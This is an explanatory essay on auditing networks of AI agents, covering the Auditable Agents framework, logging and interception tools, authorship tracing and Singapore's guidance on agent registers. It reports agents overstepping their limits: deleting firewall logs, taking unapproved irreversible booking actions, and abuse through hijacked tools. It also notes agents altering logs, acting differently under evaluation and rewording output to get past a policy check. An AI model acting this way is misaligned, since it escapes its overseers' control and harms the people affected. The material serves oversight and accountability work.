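# Auditing networks of AI agents: the records, definitions and procedures that make an audit possible

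## What it means to audit a network of agents

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Companies increasingly connect several agents, so that one looks up information, another writes and a third deals with outside systems. Auditing such a network means establishing afterwards, from evidence, what each agent did, whether it followed the rules and who is responsible for the result. The auditor is typically someone who was not present, such as a compliance officer, a regulator or an outside investigator. The practice takes its name and much of its logic from financial auditing, in which an outsider checks a company's books against accounting rules.

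### An email that discloses too much

A customer writes to a company with a question about a bill. An employee hands the question to an agent, which looks up records in the customer database and passes the drafting to a second agent. The second agent writes a reply and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, use a version of this story with a single agent to introduce the problem. The auditor who takes the complaint has to find out at least the following:

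- which records the first agent read, with what query, and what came back
- what it handed to the second agent (the whole record or an extract) and with what instructions
- whether a person or a filter checked the draft, and whether an earlier draft had failed that check
- which rule on disclosure was in force that day, and whether the email broke it
- who was responsible for each agent, and who had given it access to the records
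- whether anybody, or any agent, could have changed the evidence overnight

Nian and colleagues reduce auditing to asking what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They argue that, in most deployed agent systems, nobody can answer these questions with confidence.

The two agents in the example form an *agent network*, which is a group of agents that exchange messages, delegate tasks or share resources, whether or not anyone meant them to. The definition includes unplanned networks because networks can grow by themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand) note in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that some systems create sub-agents on their own for particular sub-tasks. When the first agent queries the database,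 it makes a *tool call*, a request to outside software. Sending the email, making a payment and running a shell command (a typed instruction to an operating system) are also tool calls.

*Delegation* means that a person or agent hands a task, and often authority, to another agent. It happens twice here, from the employee to the first agent and from the first agent to the second. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as dividing up a job. Delegation also differs from ownership. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identities, gives the example of Alice, who owns an agent and permits it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission expires automatically at the second time, but Alice remains responsible for the agent. An auditor of the email would want to know who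 owned the drafting agent and whether its permission to handle customer data was in force when it did so.

A *transcript* is the stored sequence of one agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results. The example has two transcripts, and neither is enough alone. The second agent's transcript would contain the customer data it received, but not the query that produced them. An *audit trail* is a chronological record kept so that an outsider can reconstruct and check what happened. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that the trail link technical records to approvals, waivers and named owners. The proposal covers a language model's life from training to deployment, rather than the moment-to-moment actions of agents, but the requirement seems to apply to agents too.

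### Auditing, live monitoring and pre-release testing

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people tend to use interchangeably. *Accountability* is the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system followed the rules and, if it did not, who is responsible. *Auditability* is the property of a system that produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for this, and they break it down into five conditions. *Auditing* is the process of examining the evidence. A company can have an auditable system that nobody audits. Having a system that never produced the evidence is worse, because hiring a better auditor cannot make up for the missing evidence.

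Live monitoring happens while the agents work. A notice that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published on 24 July gives as examples a warning when an agent does something unusual or forbidden, a running log of its actions and their results, and a way to stop it in the middle of a task. A monitor might have caught the email before it left, which would have been better than any audit. Nian and colleagues argue that audits are still needed because a blocked action needs an explanation, an allowed one needs a trace, and when a human overrides a block, somebody will later have to establish where the override came from. This seems right. Monitoring and auditing share much of their infrastructure, since one log can feed an alert today and an audit next month, but an audit needs more detail from that log. An operator at a dashboard may manage with the name of the tool and a warning light,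 whereas an auditor needs the content of the call, the approval and the identity of whoever asked for it.

Pre-release testing comes before an audit and concerns what a system might do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes today's outside assessments of leading AI companies as one-off snapshots, mostly of a model's capabilities, that remain valid for an unknown time. Assessments of agents may go out of date quickly. ITPro, in *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*, points out that a model may change during deployment or reach a result by a different route from the one its developers tested. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents may behave differently while being evaluated. An audit can still use test results as evidence of what the company knew when it released the agent. Usage of the word "auditing" varies in the wider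 literature, and *Frontier AI Auditing* applies it to the assessment of a whole company, including continuous monitoring.

### The technical and the administrative side

A technical audit uses logs, code and configurations to examine what the system did, while an administrative audit examines how the organisation defined, approved, supervised and answered for it. The email shows why the administrative side can't be treated as paperwork to complete once the engineering is right.

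Suppose the company has a complete, unaltered log containing every query, every message between the two agents and the exact text of the email. The auditor can see that the first agent passed on the customer's full payment history, but cannot judge whether that was wrong if nobody wrote down what the agent was for and which data it could share. The company is then free to pick a standard afterwards. To prevent this, the auditor needs a *recorded definition* of the agent, which is a dated and versioned statement of its owner, purpose, model, instructions, tools, permissions and applicable rules.

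An invented scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance suggests that an agent's technical permissions are a poor rule to audit it against. A company lets an agent that installs software patches write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider, who is outside the privileged IT group, asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. Its permissions allow it to delete the logs, but doing so would have clearly violated a written purpose such as "installs patches at the request of the IT group".

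A written rule shows what an organization intended, but auditors also need records to tell whether people followed it. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system that introduces an AI assistant that drafts notes of patient visits. A committee reviews the evaluation reports, approves a limited rollout and records that it expects clinicians to review and edit every suggestion. Several months later, the patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, in many cases after a clinician had used the assistant. To learn whether clinicians followed the rule, the investigators need to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with almost no edits, and which version and settings of the assistant were active during the visits in question. According to Ojewale and colleagues, these details are scattered across vendor documents, configuration tools and email threads in many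 current deployments.

An audit needs both kinds of record, and they have to refer to each other. In a second scenario from the same work, a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which version of the model was answering, what instructions it had, what approval covered that version and whether engineers had applied an emergency fix between the approval and the conversation. A signed approval for one version does not help if the log does not identify the version that answered the customer.

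Auditing the administrative side appears to be less established than auditing technical systems, at least when outsiders assess the leading AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares present and future practice only for technical systems, because its authors knew of no established precedents for assessing a company's risk culture or internal processes.

### Why agents are harder to audit than ordinary software

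Auditors of ordinary software can often run the program again. Given the same input and starting state, it will mostly do the same thing, so a second run is decent evidence about the first. A second run is weaker evidence for AI agents, because language models choose their words partly at random. Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, a review of research on agent networks, note that this randomness makes behaviour inconsistent and unrepeatable, which hinders traceability, verification and compliance auditing. If the company reran the email task ten times and got ten harmless emails, it would have learned something about how often the fault occurs but very little about what happened yesterday. Auditors therefore have to rely mainly on the record made at the time.

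The auditor also cannot tell from the code which steps an agent will take, because the agent chooses them while it works. In an Australian case that GovTech Review reported in *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user got what they had asked for, but had not explicitly approved these steps. A program with a fixed sequence of steps would have needed an instruction to remove the other customer, and a reviewer could have found it in the code. The case also suggests that irreversible steps most need a record. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it.

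In a network, choosing how to do a task includes choosing which agent does what. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling*, study groups of agents that organise themselves, and warn that a plausible final output can conceal incomplete or unsupported work and badly allocated responsibility. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the work behind the finished email was sound because the email reads well.

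The records an auditor needs may also be split between companies. The first agent in the example might run on the company's own servers, the second at a software vendor, and the email service at a third firm. Each would hold part of the trace, and perhaps none would be obliged to show it to the others. Nian and colleagues regard this as normal in agent deployments, and add that people routinely copy agents' output into reports, emails and ticketing systems that strip out the information about where it came from. Long chains of delegation also make responsibility harder to assign. Tomašev and colleagues expect each agent in a chain to pass a request along without questioning it as long as it breaks no hard rule, so a small misunderstanding at the start can persist to the end. Every agent may then have done roughly as instructed, and the auditor has to find the point where the instruction stopped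 matching what the person wanted.

Finally, agents can affect their own records. The agent that deleted the firewall logs did so at a person's request, but the Australian Signals Directorate also lists altering logs as something a compromised agent could do in a network, and the incidents of 2026 show that the problem occurs in practice. An unaltered log can also mislead. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because the trusted agent did perform those actions.

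### Fingerprints and signatures

One standard way to detect changes to a log is to compare digital fingerprints. A digital fingerprint, or *hash*, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same string, changing a single comma produces a different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that matches. An auditor who has yesterday's fingerprint of the log, stored where the agents could not reach it, can check whether the log has changed since.

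A *digital signature* is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can add to a record, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It ties the record to the key's holder and exposes any later change. A thief who has copied the secret key can also make signatures that pass the check.

Engineers call records protected in these ways *tamper-evident*, meaning that someone can still alter or destroy them, but the change will show. Neither technique makes a record true or complete. If an agent leaves a step out of its log or writes down something false, the log can still be hashed and signed, and the procurement log above would pass both checks.

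Each of the eight cases below contains something an outsider can examine: a definition, a rule in force or in draft, an experiment with a measured result, or an incident that someone had to reconstruct. Some cases are more technical and others more administrative. One, on trading algorithms, comes from a field that already has an audit regime.

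## Five conditions for a sound audit: the "Auditable Agents" framework

An auditor who investigates the disclosed email should be able to reach a verdict. Nian and colleagues write the verdict as a list of five items, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The action under audit is s, here the sending of the email, and c is its context. The finding ν is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated rule. The responsible party is r, which may be one component or a whole *responsibility chain*, the sequence of people, agents and tools that led from a request to an action. The last item, σ, is whatever protects the supporting record from alteration. Each item has a matching condition, and Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs all five, because a verdict missing any item is incomplete or untrustworthy.

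Nian and colleagues present the framework in a position paper accepted at an ACL 2026 workshop. The paper mainly offers definitions and an argument. Most of the supporting experiments used tools that members of the same group had built and described elsewhere, so these results are weaker evidence than independent tests would be.

### The five conditions and their measures

*Action recoverability* means that an auditor can reconstruct from the record the actions that rules apply to. These include tool calls, file operations, approvals and delegations, but not every internal state of the model. Nian and colleagues measure it by action coverage rate and record fidelity. The action coverage rate is the share of these actions that left any trace in the record. Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the record preserves for each recorded action. If a log notes every call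 to the customer database but omits the queries and results, its coverage is perfect but its fidelity is close to zero.

*Lifecycle coverage* concerns the phases of a run, such as retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs. Suppose the log contains a database query and the email that went out, but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second version. The auditor then cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the check. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of phases that appear in the record, and gap burden is the total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time. A record that covers 90% of the phases may lack a single step or a thousand. "Auditable Agents" leaves open whether a phase missing from the record never happened or was not recorded. Telling these apart may require explicit markers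 at the start and end of each phase.

*Policy checkability* means that the record contains enough to decide whether the system kept the rules. The framework covers only structural policies, rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". The result of checking such a rule against the record is comply, violate or undecidable. The structural policy decidability rate is the share of rules that get a definite answer. Audit detection latency is the time between a violation and the earliest moment at which it can be detected from the record.

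*Responsibility attribution* means the auditor can trace an action from whatever carried it out back to the person or organisation that started it. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions whose whole chain can be recovered, and attribution chain depth is the average number of links recovered. In a network, the log might show that agent B called an outside service and received sensitive data, but not that agent A had given B the task. When several agents cause an outcome together, the auditor has to recover a graph of which agents influenced which, because a chain can't describe what happened.

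*Evidence integrity* means that the auditor can trust the record itself. The framework has four levels:

- Level 0: nothing protects the record, so someone can change an entry unnoticed.
- Level 1: the record is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link binds them together.
- Level 2: the entries form a hash chain, in which each contains a fingerprint of the one before, so changing one breaks the links after it.
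- Level 3: entries or batches have digital signatures, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the system that produced them.

The verification cost is the time it takes to verify the whole record. The levels describe the type of protection but not who holds the signing key, so a company whose agents can use the key might reach level 3 even though an agent could rewrite the record and sign it again.

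The other four conditions depend on integrity, because an auditor can't rely on evidence that someone may have edited, even if it looks complete. Policy checkability also depends on action recoverability and lifecycle coverage, since an auditor can't check a rule against an action or phase missing from the record. Responsibility attribution is separate from compliance, since an auditor may know that an email broke a rule without knowing who caused it.

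Nian and colleagues turn the conditions into a definition by requiring an auditable run to meet a threshold on each of seven measures: action coverage, fidelity, phase coverage, gap burden, decidability, attribution completeness and integrity level. Detection latency, chain depth and verification cost describe how good or how burdensome the audit is, but do not decide whether it is possible. The thresholds are set separately for each deployment, and the paper offers no empirical guidance for choosing them. Two companies with identical logs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether their systems are auditable, and a company that wants to pass can choose low thresholds.

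### How one missing field can defeat an audit

Proposition 1 in the paper concerns the format of the record. Take a rule π, the set F of fields needed to decide it, and the set S of steps whose records could supply those fields. If some field in F is absent from the record of every step in S, then π is undecidable, because even the combined records lack a field needed to decide it. A developer can therefore make a whole class of rules uncheckable by leaving out one column, and logging more events in the same format will not help.

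Suppose two agents take ten actions to which a company's rules apply. The first makes five database queries and hands work to the second twice, and the second sends three emails. The log contains the queries and emails but neither handoff, so action coverage is 8/10, or 0.8.

Suppose an auditor needs four fields for each action: the tool, the arguments, the result and the approval. The log's format has no approval field, so each of the eight entries has only three of the four, and fidelity is 0.75. Fidelity is an average over logged actions only, so the two missing handoffs do not lower it. Across all ten actions, the auditor has 24 of the 40 fields needed, or 0.6, which is lower than either measure alone.

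The company has six rules:

- agents may query only the customer table
- no query may return more than one customer
- emails may go only to the address on file
- emails may not have attachments
- a person must approve every email before it goes out
- a person must approve every query that returns payment details

The auditor can decide the first four from the tool, the arguments and the result. The last two need the missing approval field, so they are undecidable and the decidability rate is 4/6, or about 0.67. The rate would be the same with eight million entries in this format. If the company added the field and filled it in, fidelity and decidability would both rise to 1, while coverage would stay at 0.8.

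The missing handoffs cause a separate problem, which an approval field would not fix. Suppose the log links the first agent's queries to the employee who asked for them. The auditor then has a full responsibility chain for the five queries, but the chains for the three emails stop at the second agent and the handoffs have no entries, so attribution completeness is 5/10.

Leaving the field blank in one entry is different from omitting it from the format. If seven entries had all four fields and one email lacked its approval, fidelity would be about 0.97. Proposition 1 would not apply, because the field exists elsewhere in the record. But the auditor could not confirm that a person had approved every email, and the email with the blank might be the one that caused the complaint. A high average therefore gives little assurance when the investigation concerns a single action.

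The example also relies on knowing that there were ten actions. An auditor with only the log sees eight and has no obvious way to calculate coverage, so this measure seems better suited to tests in which the developer knows what happened. An incomplete log can still prove a violation, since one email to the wrong address is enough, but three logged emails to the right address prove compliance only if the auditor knows that no others were sent.

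### What can be seen before, during and after a run

Nian and colleagues sort the ways of meeting the conditions into *detect*, *enforce* and *recover*, according to when they happen.

Detection means examining code, settings and third-party components before deployment. For the email system, a scan could reveal that the email function writes no structured log and that the database query has no mechanism for approval. Neither finding shows that a violation will occur, but the developer can fix both problems before an incident. A scan cannot show what the agents will do or whether the log of a real run will be complete, so "Auditable Agents" rates detection as partial support for all five conditions.

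Enforce means placing software between the agents and their tools while they work. The software can hold the email, compare it with the rules, ask a person for approval and write a protected record of the decision. This is the only point at which anyone can both observe a live action and create protected evidence of it, and "Auditable Agents" rates it as direct support for every condition except responsibility attribution. However, the software records only the actions that pass through it. It also tends to identify the agent that made a call more reliably than the people and agents behind the request.

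Recover means reconstructing events afterwards from whatever evidence remains. The auditor assigns responsibility at this stage, but no later analysis can supply a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere. A later signature also cannot show that a record was unaltered before it was signed. If the company signs the email log on the morning after the complaint, the signature can show that nobody has altered the log since that morning, but someone may have altered it overnight.

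"Auditable Agents" argues that a system needs detection, enforcement and recovery, which follows fairly directly from these limits. The system depends mostly on enforcement, though, because if enforcement produces no usable record, detection can only have predicted the problem and recovery has little evidence to use. In a network that spans several companies, each company therefore has to run enforcement software within its own boundary, and the paper lists combining partial records from several parties as an open problem.

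### Do agent projects lack the necessary records?

To show that the gap is real, Nian and colleagues use a scanner from their own group. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes how the scanner examines an agent's code and settings without running the agent. Some of its 57 rules trace whether text from a user or a model can reach a dangerous operation, such as one that executes code. Others look for exposed passwords, or for excessive permissions in the settings of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The developers built a benchmark of 22 code samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. The scanner found 40 of them and raised 6 false alarms, while two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11. Agent Audit covers mainly Python and does not follow data from one function to another.

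When run on six prominent open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, it produced 617 security findings and classed 269 of them as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model.

These security findings bear only indirectly on auditing. Nian and colleagues reason that a system with unvalidated inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions, and that one whose agents do not authenticate each other cannot support attribution. Their argument has some merit. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, they found that an add-on had instructed the agent to modify a file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. An attacker could use such a file to change the agent without leaving an obvious sign. But the number of security flaws in a project does not show whether it logs its tool calls, so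 the 617 findings do not show which of the six projects keep usable records.

The figure of 617 is also not a count of confirmed vulnerabilities. In the OpenClaw scan, a newer version of the tool produced 680 raw findings, and automatic triage classed 615 as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its plugins by design. Of the remaining 65, the triage confirmed 31 and left 34 for manual review. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared Agent Audit with its own competing tool. In two other projects, it confirmed only three of the vulnerabilities Agent Audit reported and found many false positives.

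*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a survey from outside the group, supports the paper's claim more directly than the security findings do, because it concerns the records themselves. It examines harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and lets it act as an agent. It found no log of security events in 40% of the projects and structured logs, with details such as times and user identities, in 20%. Only 5% had tamper-evident records.

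### Aegis: checking and recording each tool call

Another possible objection is that good records would slow agents down too much. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a layer that intercepts each tool call before it runs. The layer extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including text in nested structures, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks or data leaks. It then applies the company's rules and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The agent pauses for up to five minutes during a review. Aegis signs a record of each decision and links the records in a hash chain, which puts it at level 3.

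Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks they had assembled, including 11 that injected hostile database commands and 11 that used prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. Aegis blocked all 48. On 500 harmless tool calls, it raised 6 false alarms (1.2%), all over legitimate database queries that used an "or" condition. They also timed 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, whereas a language model commonly takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

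The perfect score on attacks is the least informative of these results, because the attacks used known techniques, which a pattern-based filter should handle well. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may miss new variants. An audit depends more on the record and the delay it adds, and other developers also report small delays. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a comparable layer with signed records. That is about six times slower, and he works for a company in this business, but the delay is still small next to the model's own. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes another such system, in which writing one entry to a hash chain took 0.73 microseconds, so the tamper-evident part of the record seems to add almost no delay.

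Two gaps in Aegis matter more for a network than the few milliseconds do. Aegis cannot record a call that an agent makes outside the software it instruments, so an agent with another route to the mail server could send the email without leaving a record. It also does not record the full chain of delegation, only the session and the agent that made the call. In the email case, the auditor would learn that the second agent sent the message but might still have to find out who asked it to.

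### Identifying authors when the logs are gone

Often an auditor has only the final text, for instance because someone pasted an agent's output into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this situation called implicit execution tracing. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a weighted list of candidates. The method uses a secret key for each agent to shift these weights slightly, which leaves a statistical pattern in the agent's text. An auditor with all the keys can later run a program that slides a 64-token window along the text, scores it against each key and looks for places where the author changes. In tests on two sets of maths problems, the shift did not significantly affect how often the model answered correctly.

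They tested this on networks of four to six agents, all running the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, using only the combined text without names. The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. General-purpose language models that had to guess which agent wrote what stayed below 33%. A statistical method that used no embedded pattern reached 72.9% to 76.6%, so the keys added roughly 5 to 12 percentage points in these settings.

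The same paper reports far lower results for a harder task, in which a model had to determine which agent was responsible for a failed run, using benchmark records with the agents' names removed. With tracing, the model named the right agent in 21.51–24.45% of cases, depending on the procedure, and without tracing in at most 4.17%. Even with all the names in place, it succeeded in only about 33–54% of cases, so much of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of judging who caused a failure rather than working out who wrote what.

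The method works only with agents prepared in advance, because each agent has to embed its pattern as it writes and the auditor has to hold the keys. Ordinary editing weakens the pattern. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the segments with unmarked text, token accuracy fell by 5.6 points. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the pattern.

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on a rival method, argues that patterns in tokens are unsuitable for agents. Agent logs typically store tool calls and their arguments but discard most of the tokens in which a pattern could survive. Agents also often have only one sensible tool to choose, so changing the odds of that choice makes their work worse. This criticism is weaker when the text survives, as it does with the email. But a two-line email would barely fill one window, and even a confident match would show only which agent wrote the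 words, not which customer records the agent had read. Nian and colleagues accept that this kind of recovery cannot check rules or repair a tampered record, and they do not offer it as a substitute for logging.

### Weak points in the argument

Yue Zhao is an author of the framework and of all three tools, and other authors overlap. Nian and colleagues disclose this and say that independent replication would strengthen their case. The outside results on harnesses and on the overhead of interception help somewhat, but they do not test the framework. The paper does not measure all five conditions on a single deployed system and reach a verdict. All the systems scanned are open source, and a bank's internal agents might have far better records, or worse ones.

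The restriction to structural rules is probably more serious in practice. The complaint about the email is that it disclosed something it should not have. A program can check whether a person approved the email or whether it went to the right address, but it cannot easily check whether a sentence would let a reader identify a customer. *Auditable Agents* names this rule as one outside its framework. A company could therefore score 1 on decidability while the rule people care most about is missing from the list. *The Auditable AI Ecosystem*, a page on the group's later work, describes an extension from single actions to broader claims. The extension fixes the policy, the scope, the records, the people or systems that write them and the decision rule before the verdict. This would at least stop an auditor from choosing the standard after seeing the evidence.

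Nian and colleagues base their claim that five conditions are enough on the form of the verdict and on how they classify other candidate conditions. They consider timeliness already part of policy checkability, through detection latency, and interpretability largely part of record fidelity. They class privacy as a constraint on how to design an audit rather than a condition for one. They acknowledge that this isn't a formal proof and that future systems, such as robots, might require further conditions.

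The sorting seems debatable even for present systems, and access to the record is one example. A company may hold a complete, signed record and refuse to show it to an outsider, or delete it after a month. No outside audit would then be possible, however good every measure was at the time of the run. One could call access another constraint, as "Auditable Agents" does with privacy, but then the five conditions are sufficient only for an auditor who already has the record. That may be a reasonable assumption for a company's own compliance team, but getting the record may be the hardest part for a regulator or an injured customer. The framework also takes the rules as given, so it cannot replace a recorded definition of each agent.

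None of this undermines the more modest claim that each condition can fail on its own. The examples of the missing query, the hidden retry, the absent approval field, the broken chain and the editable log are convincing, and a company could check for these faults without accepting the formal definition.

### The authors' replies to objections

Nian and colleagues answer four objections, including the view, discussed earlier, that live blocking matters more than auditing. Another objection is that existing monitoring tools are enough, since they already trace prompts and tool calls. Nian and colleagues reply that a dashboard can display all of this and still omit approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against tampering. According to a survey they cite of 17 such tools, links between steps may also be missing. This describes the tools fairly, but they give no reason why the makers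 could not add the missing fields and signatures, so the disagreement may be mostly about what to call the improved tools.

Others expect the need for audits to shrink as developers get better at alignment, which means training models to behave as intended. "Auditable Agents" answers that many failures come from the deployment: a tool changes, an outside service behaves differently, a person approves the wrong thing, or several agents interact badly. Even a perfectly aligned model in a poorly instrumented system would leave an auditor nothing to examine. This seems to be the strongest of the four replies, because it holds no matter how good the model becomes. In the email story, for example, the second agent may have behaved impeccably with data it should never have received.

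"Auditable Agents" responds to concerns about overhead and privacy by citing the 8.3 milliseconds and suggesting selective recording, or redacting sensitive fields, encrypting them or keeping only their fingerprints. The figure answers the concern about delay but does not cover storage or the staff time that reviews take. The answer on privacy is less complete, because a record is useful when it contains full arguments and results. In the email case these consist of customer data, so a thorough audit trail becomes a second place from which the data can leak. The paper acknowledges in its limitations that it has not established which privacy techniques keep enough detail for an audit.

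### The Auditability Card

The paper proposes an *Auditability Card* for immediate use, a short disclosure modelled on the model cards that developers publish with machine-learning models. It has six questions, one for each condition and one about missing logs. The paper includes a partially completed card for Aegis as an illustration.

| Question | Answer for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision |
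| Which phases does the record cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls as separate states, but not delegation chains |
| Which rules can a program check? | Configurable structural rules, with the decision stored beside each call |
| What responsibility chain is available? | The immediate executor and the session, with only part of the chain behind them |
| What protects the record from changes? | Signatures and a hash chain (level 3) |
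| What happens when logs are missing or detached from the output? | No built-in recovery, so the auditor depends on outside evidence |

Nian and colleagues want papers to include the card if they claim an agent is safe or ready for deployment, and they want benchmarks to require it alongside performance scores. Agent frameworks could fill in part of the card automatically from their settings, and marketplaces for agent add-ons could require it for publication.

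The Aegis card shows why this could be useful. A buyer who read only that the product keeps signed, tamper-evident records might wrongly assume that it could trace responsibility through a network. The second and fourth answers correct that assumption. But the card is still a statement by the developer, and it requires neither the measures defined earlier in the paper nor an outside check. It also has no line for the agent's owner or purpose, which are both part of a recorded definition.

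## Recording what each agent is: Singapore's guidance and the AI Agent Index

The "Auditable Agents" framework takes an agent's rules as given, but someone in the company has to write them down, and an auditor has to find the version that applied when the agent acted.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to pay refunds. Version 3 of the agent's instructions lets it pay up to $200 without approval. Version 4, which takes effect at 09:00 on 1 June, requires a supervisor's approval for any refund over $100. The log shows that at 09:20 that day the agent paid a customer $150 without approval. Version 3 allows this refund and version 4 forbids it, but the log entry would be the same under either version.

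A dated history of the instructions would show that version 4 was in force, but the agent may still have been running version 3. If the server loaded the new text only at 10:00, the agent followed the instructions it had, and the fault lies with whoever rolled out the change. If the agent already had version 4, it ignored its limit. To determine fault, the auditor therefore needs to know both which version was in force and which one the agent had loaded. The first belongs in a register, a list of the company's agents and their definitions, and the second belongs in the log entry.

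A version number alone is weak evidence, since someone can edit the text of version 4 without changing the number. A fingerprint of the whole definition, copied into each log entry, would expose the edit. Even then, it can be unclear which rules applied. If the rules changed after the agent promised the refund at 08:58 but before it paid at 09:03, the answer depends on whether tasks already under way finish under the old rules. The definition should specify this in advance.

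### What a recorded definition holds

For the refund agent, a full definition might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | refund-agent-07, which the shop never reuses |
| Accountable owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Purpose | To refund customers for returned or faulty goods |
| Model version | The exact release and its settings |
| Instructions | The full text of version 4 |
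| Tools and their versions | Order lookup 2.3, payment tool 5.1 |
| Permissions | Read orders, pay up to $500 per refund |
| Applicable rules | Supervisor's approval above $100, payment only to the original card |
| Approver | The finance manager, 28 May |
| Dates of validity | From 09:00 on 1 June until replaced |

Permissions and rules are separate entries because a tool may allow what a rule forbids, as with the agent that deleted the firewall logs. Here, the payment tool would allow the $150 refund. Tool versions matter because a tool can change while the agent's text stays the same. If payment tool 5.2 read amounts in dollars and 5.1 had read them in cents, a call that used to pay $3 would pay $300.

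The owner and the approver should usually be different people. The owner is responsible for the agent from day to day, while the approver can confirm that someone other than the owner looked at version 4 before it went live. A team name is a poor entry for either, because the team may have been reorganised by the time an investigator arrives, perhaps a year later.

### Changes, retirement and short-lived agents

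Any change to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or rules should create a new version with its own approval and start date. If version 4 causes trouble and the shop restores the version 3 text, it should call the result version 5, because otherwise "version 3" refers to two separate periods. If an emergency fix has to go live before anyone approves it, the record needs the time of the fix, the name of the person who made it and the later approval. Some agents can also rewrite files that steer their later behaviour, as the OpenClaw add-on did. In practice each such edit changes the agent's definition, even though no person decided on it, so the company needs to save a copy of the file whenever it changes.

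When a company retires an agent, it has to delete the agent, withdraw its passwords and keys, reassign its unfinished tasks, and record when it was retired and by whom. The company also has to keep the agent's old definitions for at least as long as its logs, which are hard to interpret without them. Leftover software can do damage. Knight Capital, a trading firm discussed in the next section, lost huge sums after a faulty update reactivated code the firm had stopped using years earlier.

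Agents that other agents create are harder to register, because they may exist for only a few seconds. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public whether the data attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. Using both seems reasonable. If the refund agent starts 300 helpers to check 300 receipts, the shop can register one definition of "receipt checker" and write a short log entry for each helper. The entry would give the helper's identifier, the version of the definition, the agent that created it, the task, the permissions it received, and its start and end times. By default, the owner of the refund agent would be responsible for the helpers.

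This works only if the helpers come from a template. When an agent writes a helper's instructions itself, no approved text exists, so the log has to store those instructions in full. The register can still hold a rule about what the parent agent may create, for example that no helper may make payments.

### What Singapore's documents ask for

In May 2026 Singapore organised an international meeting on AI safety research. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI developers and government institutes, worked on the consensus report that followed in July. A companion volume on agents sets out ten principles. One of them is auditability, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

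The duties fall on different parties:

- Agent developers build the logging. It should capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters and outputs, outcomes, and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. Developers also provide an interface where users can inspect what the agent did for them.
- Deployers, meaning the organisations that put the agent to work, fit the logging to their own setting, protect the logs against tampering and use them for alerts and incident response.
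- Whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that hands out tasks and passes results between agents, keeps the audit trails coherent across agents and across companies.

The last duty is the most useful for agent networks, because it assigns a job that each company could otherwise leave to the others. In the shop, the orchestration software starts the receipt checkers, so its operator would have to make sure that their logs link back to the refund agent. But some networks have no orchestration layer, such as when two companies' agents meet on a website and start exchanging messages. The principle doesn't cover who should link the records in that case.

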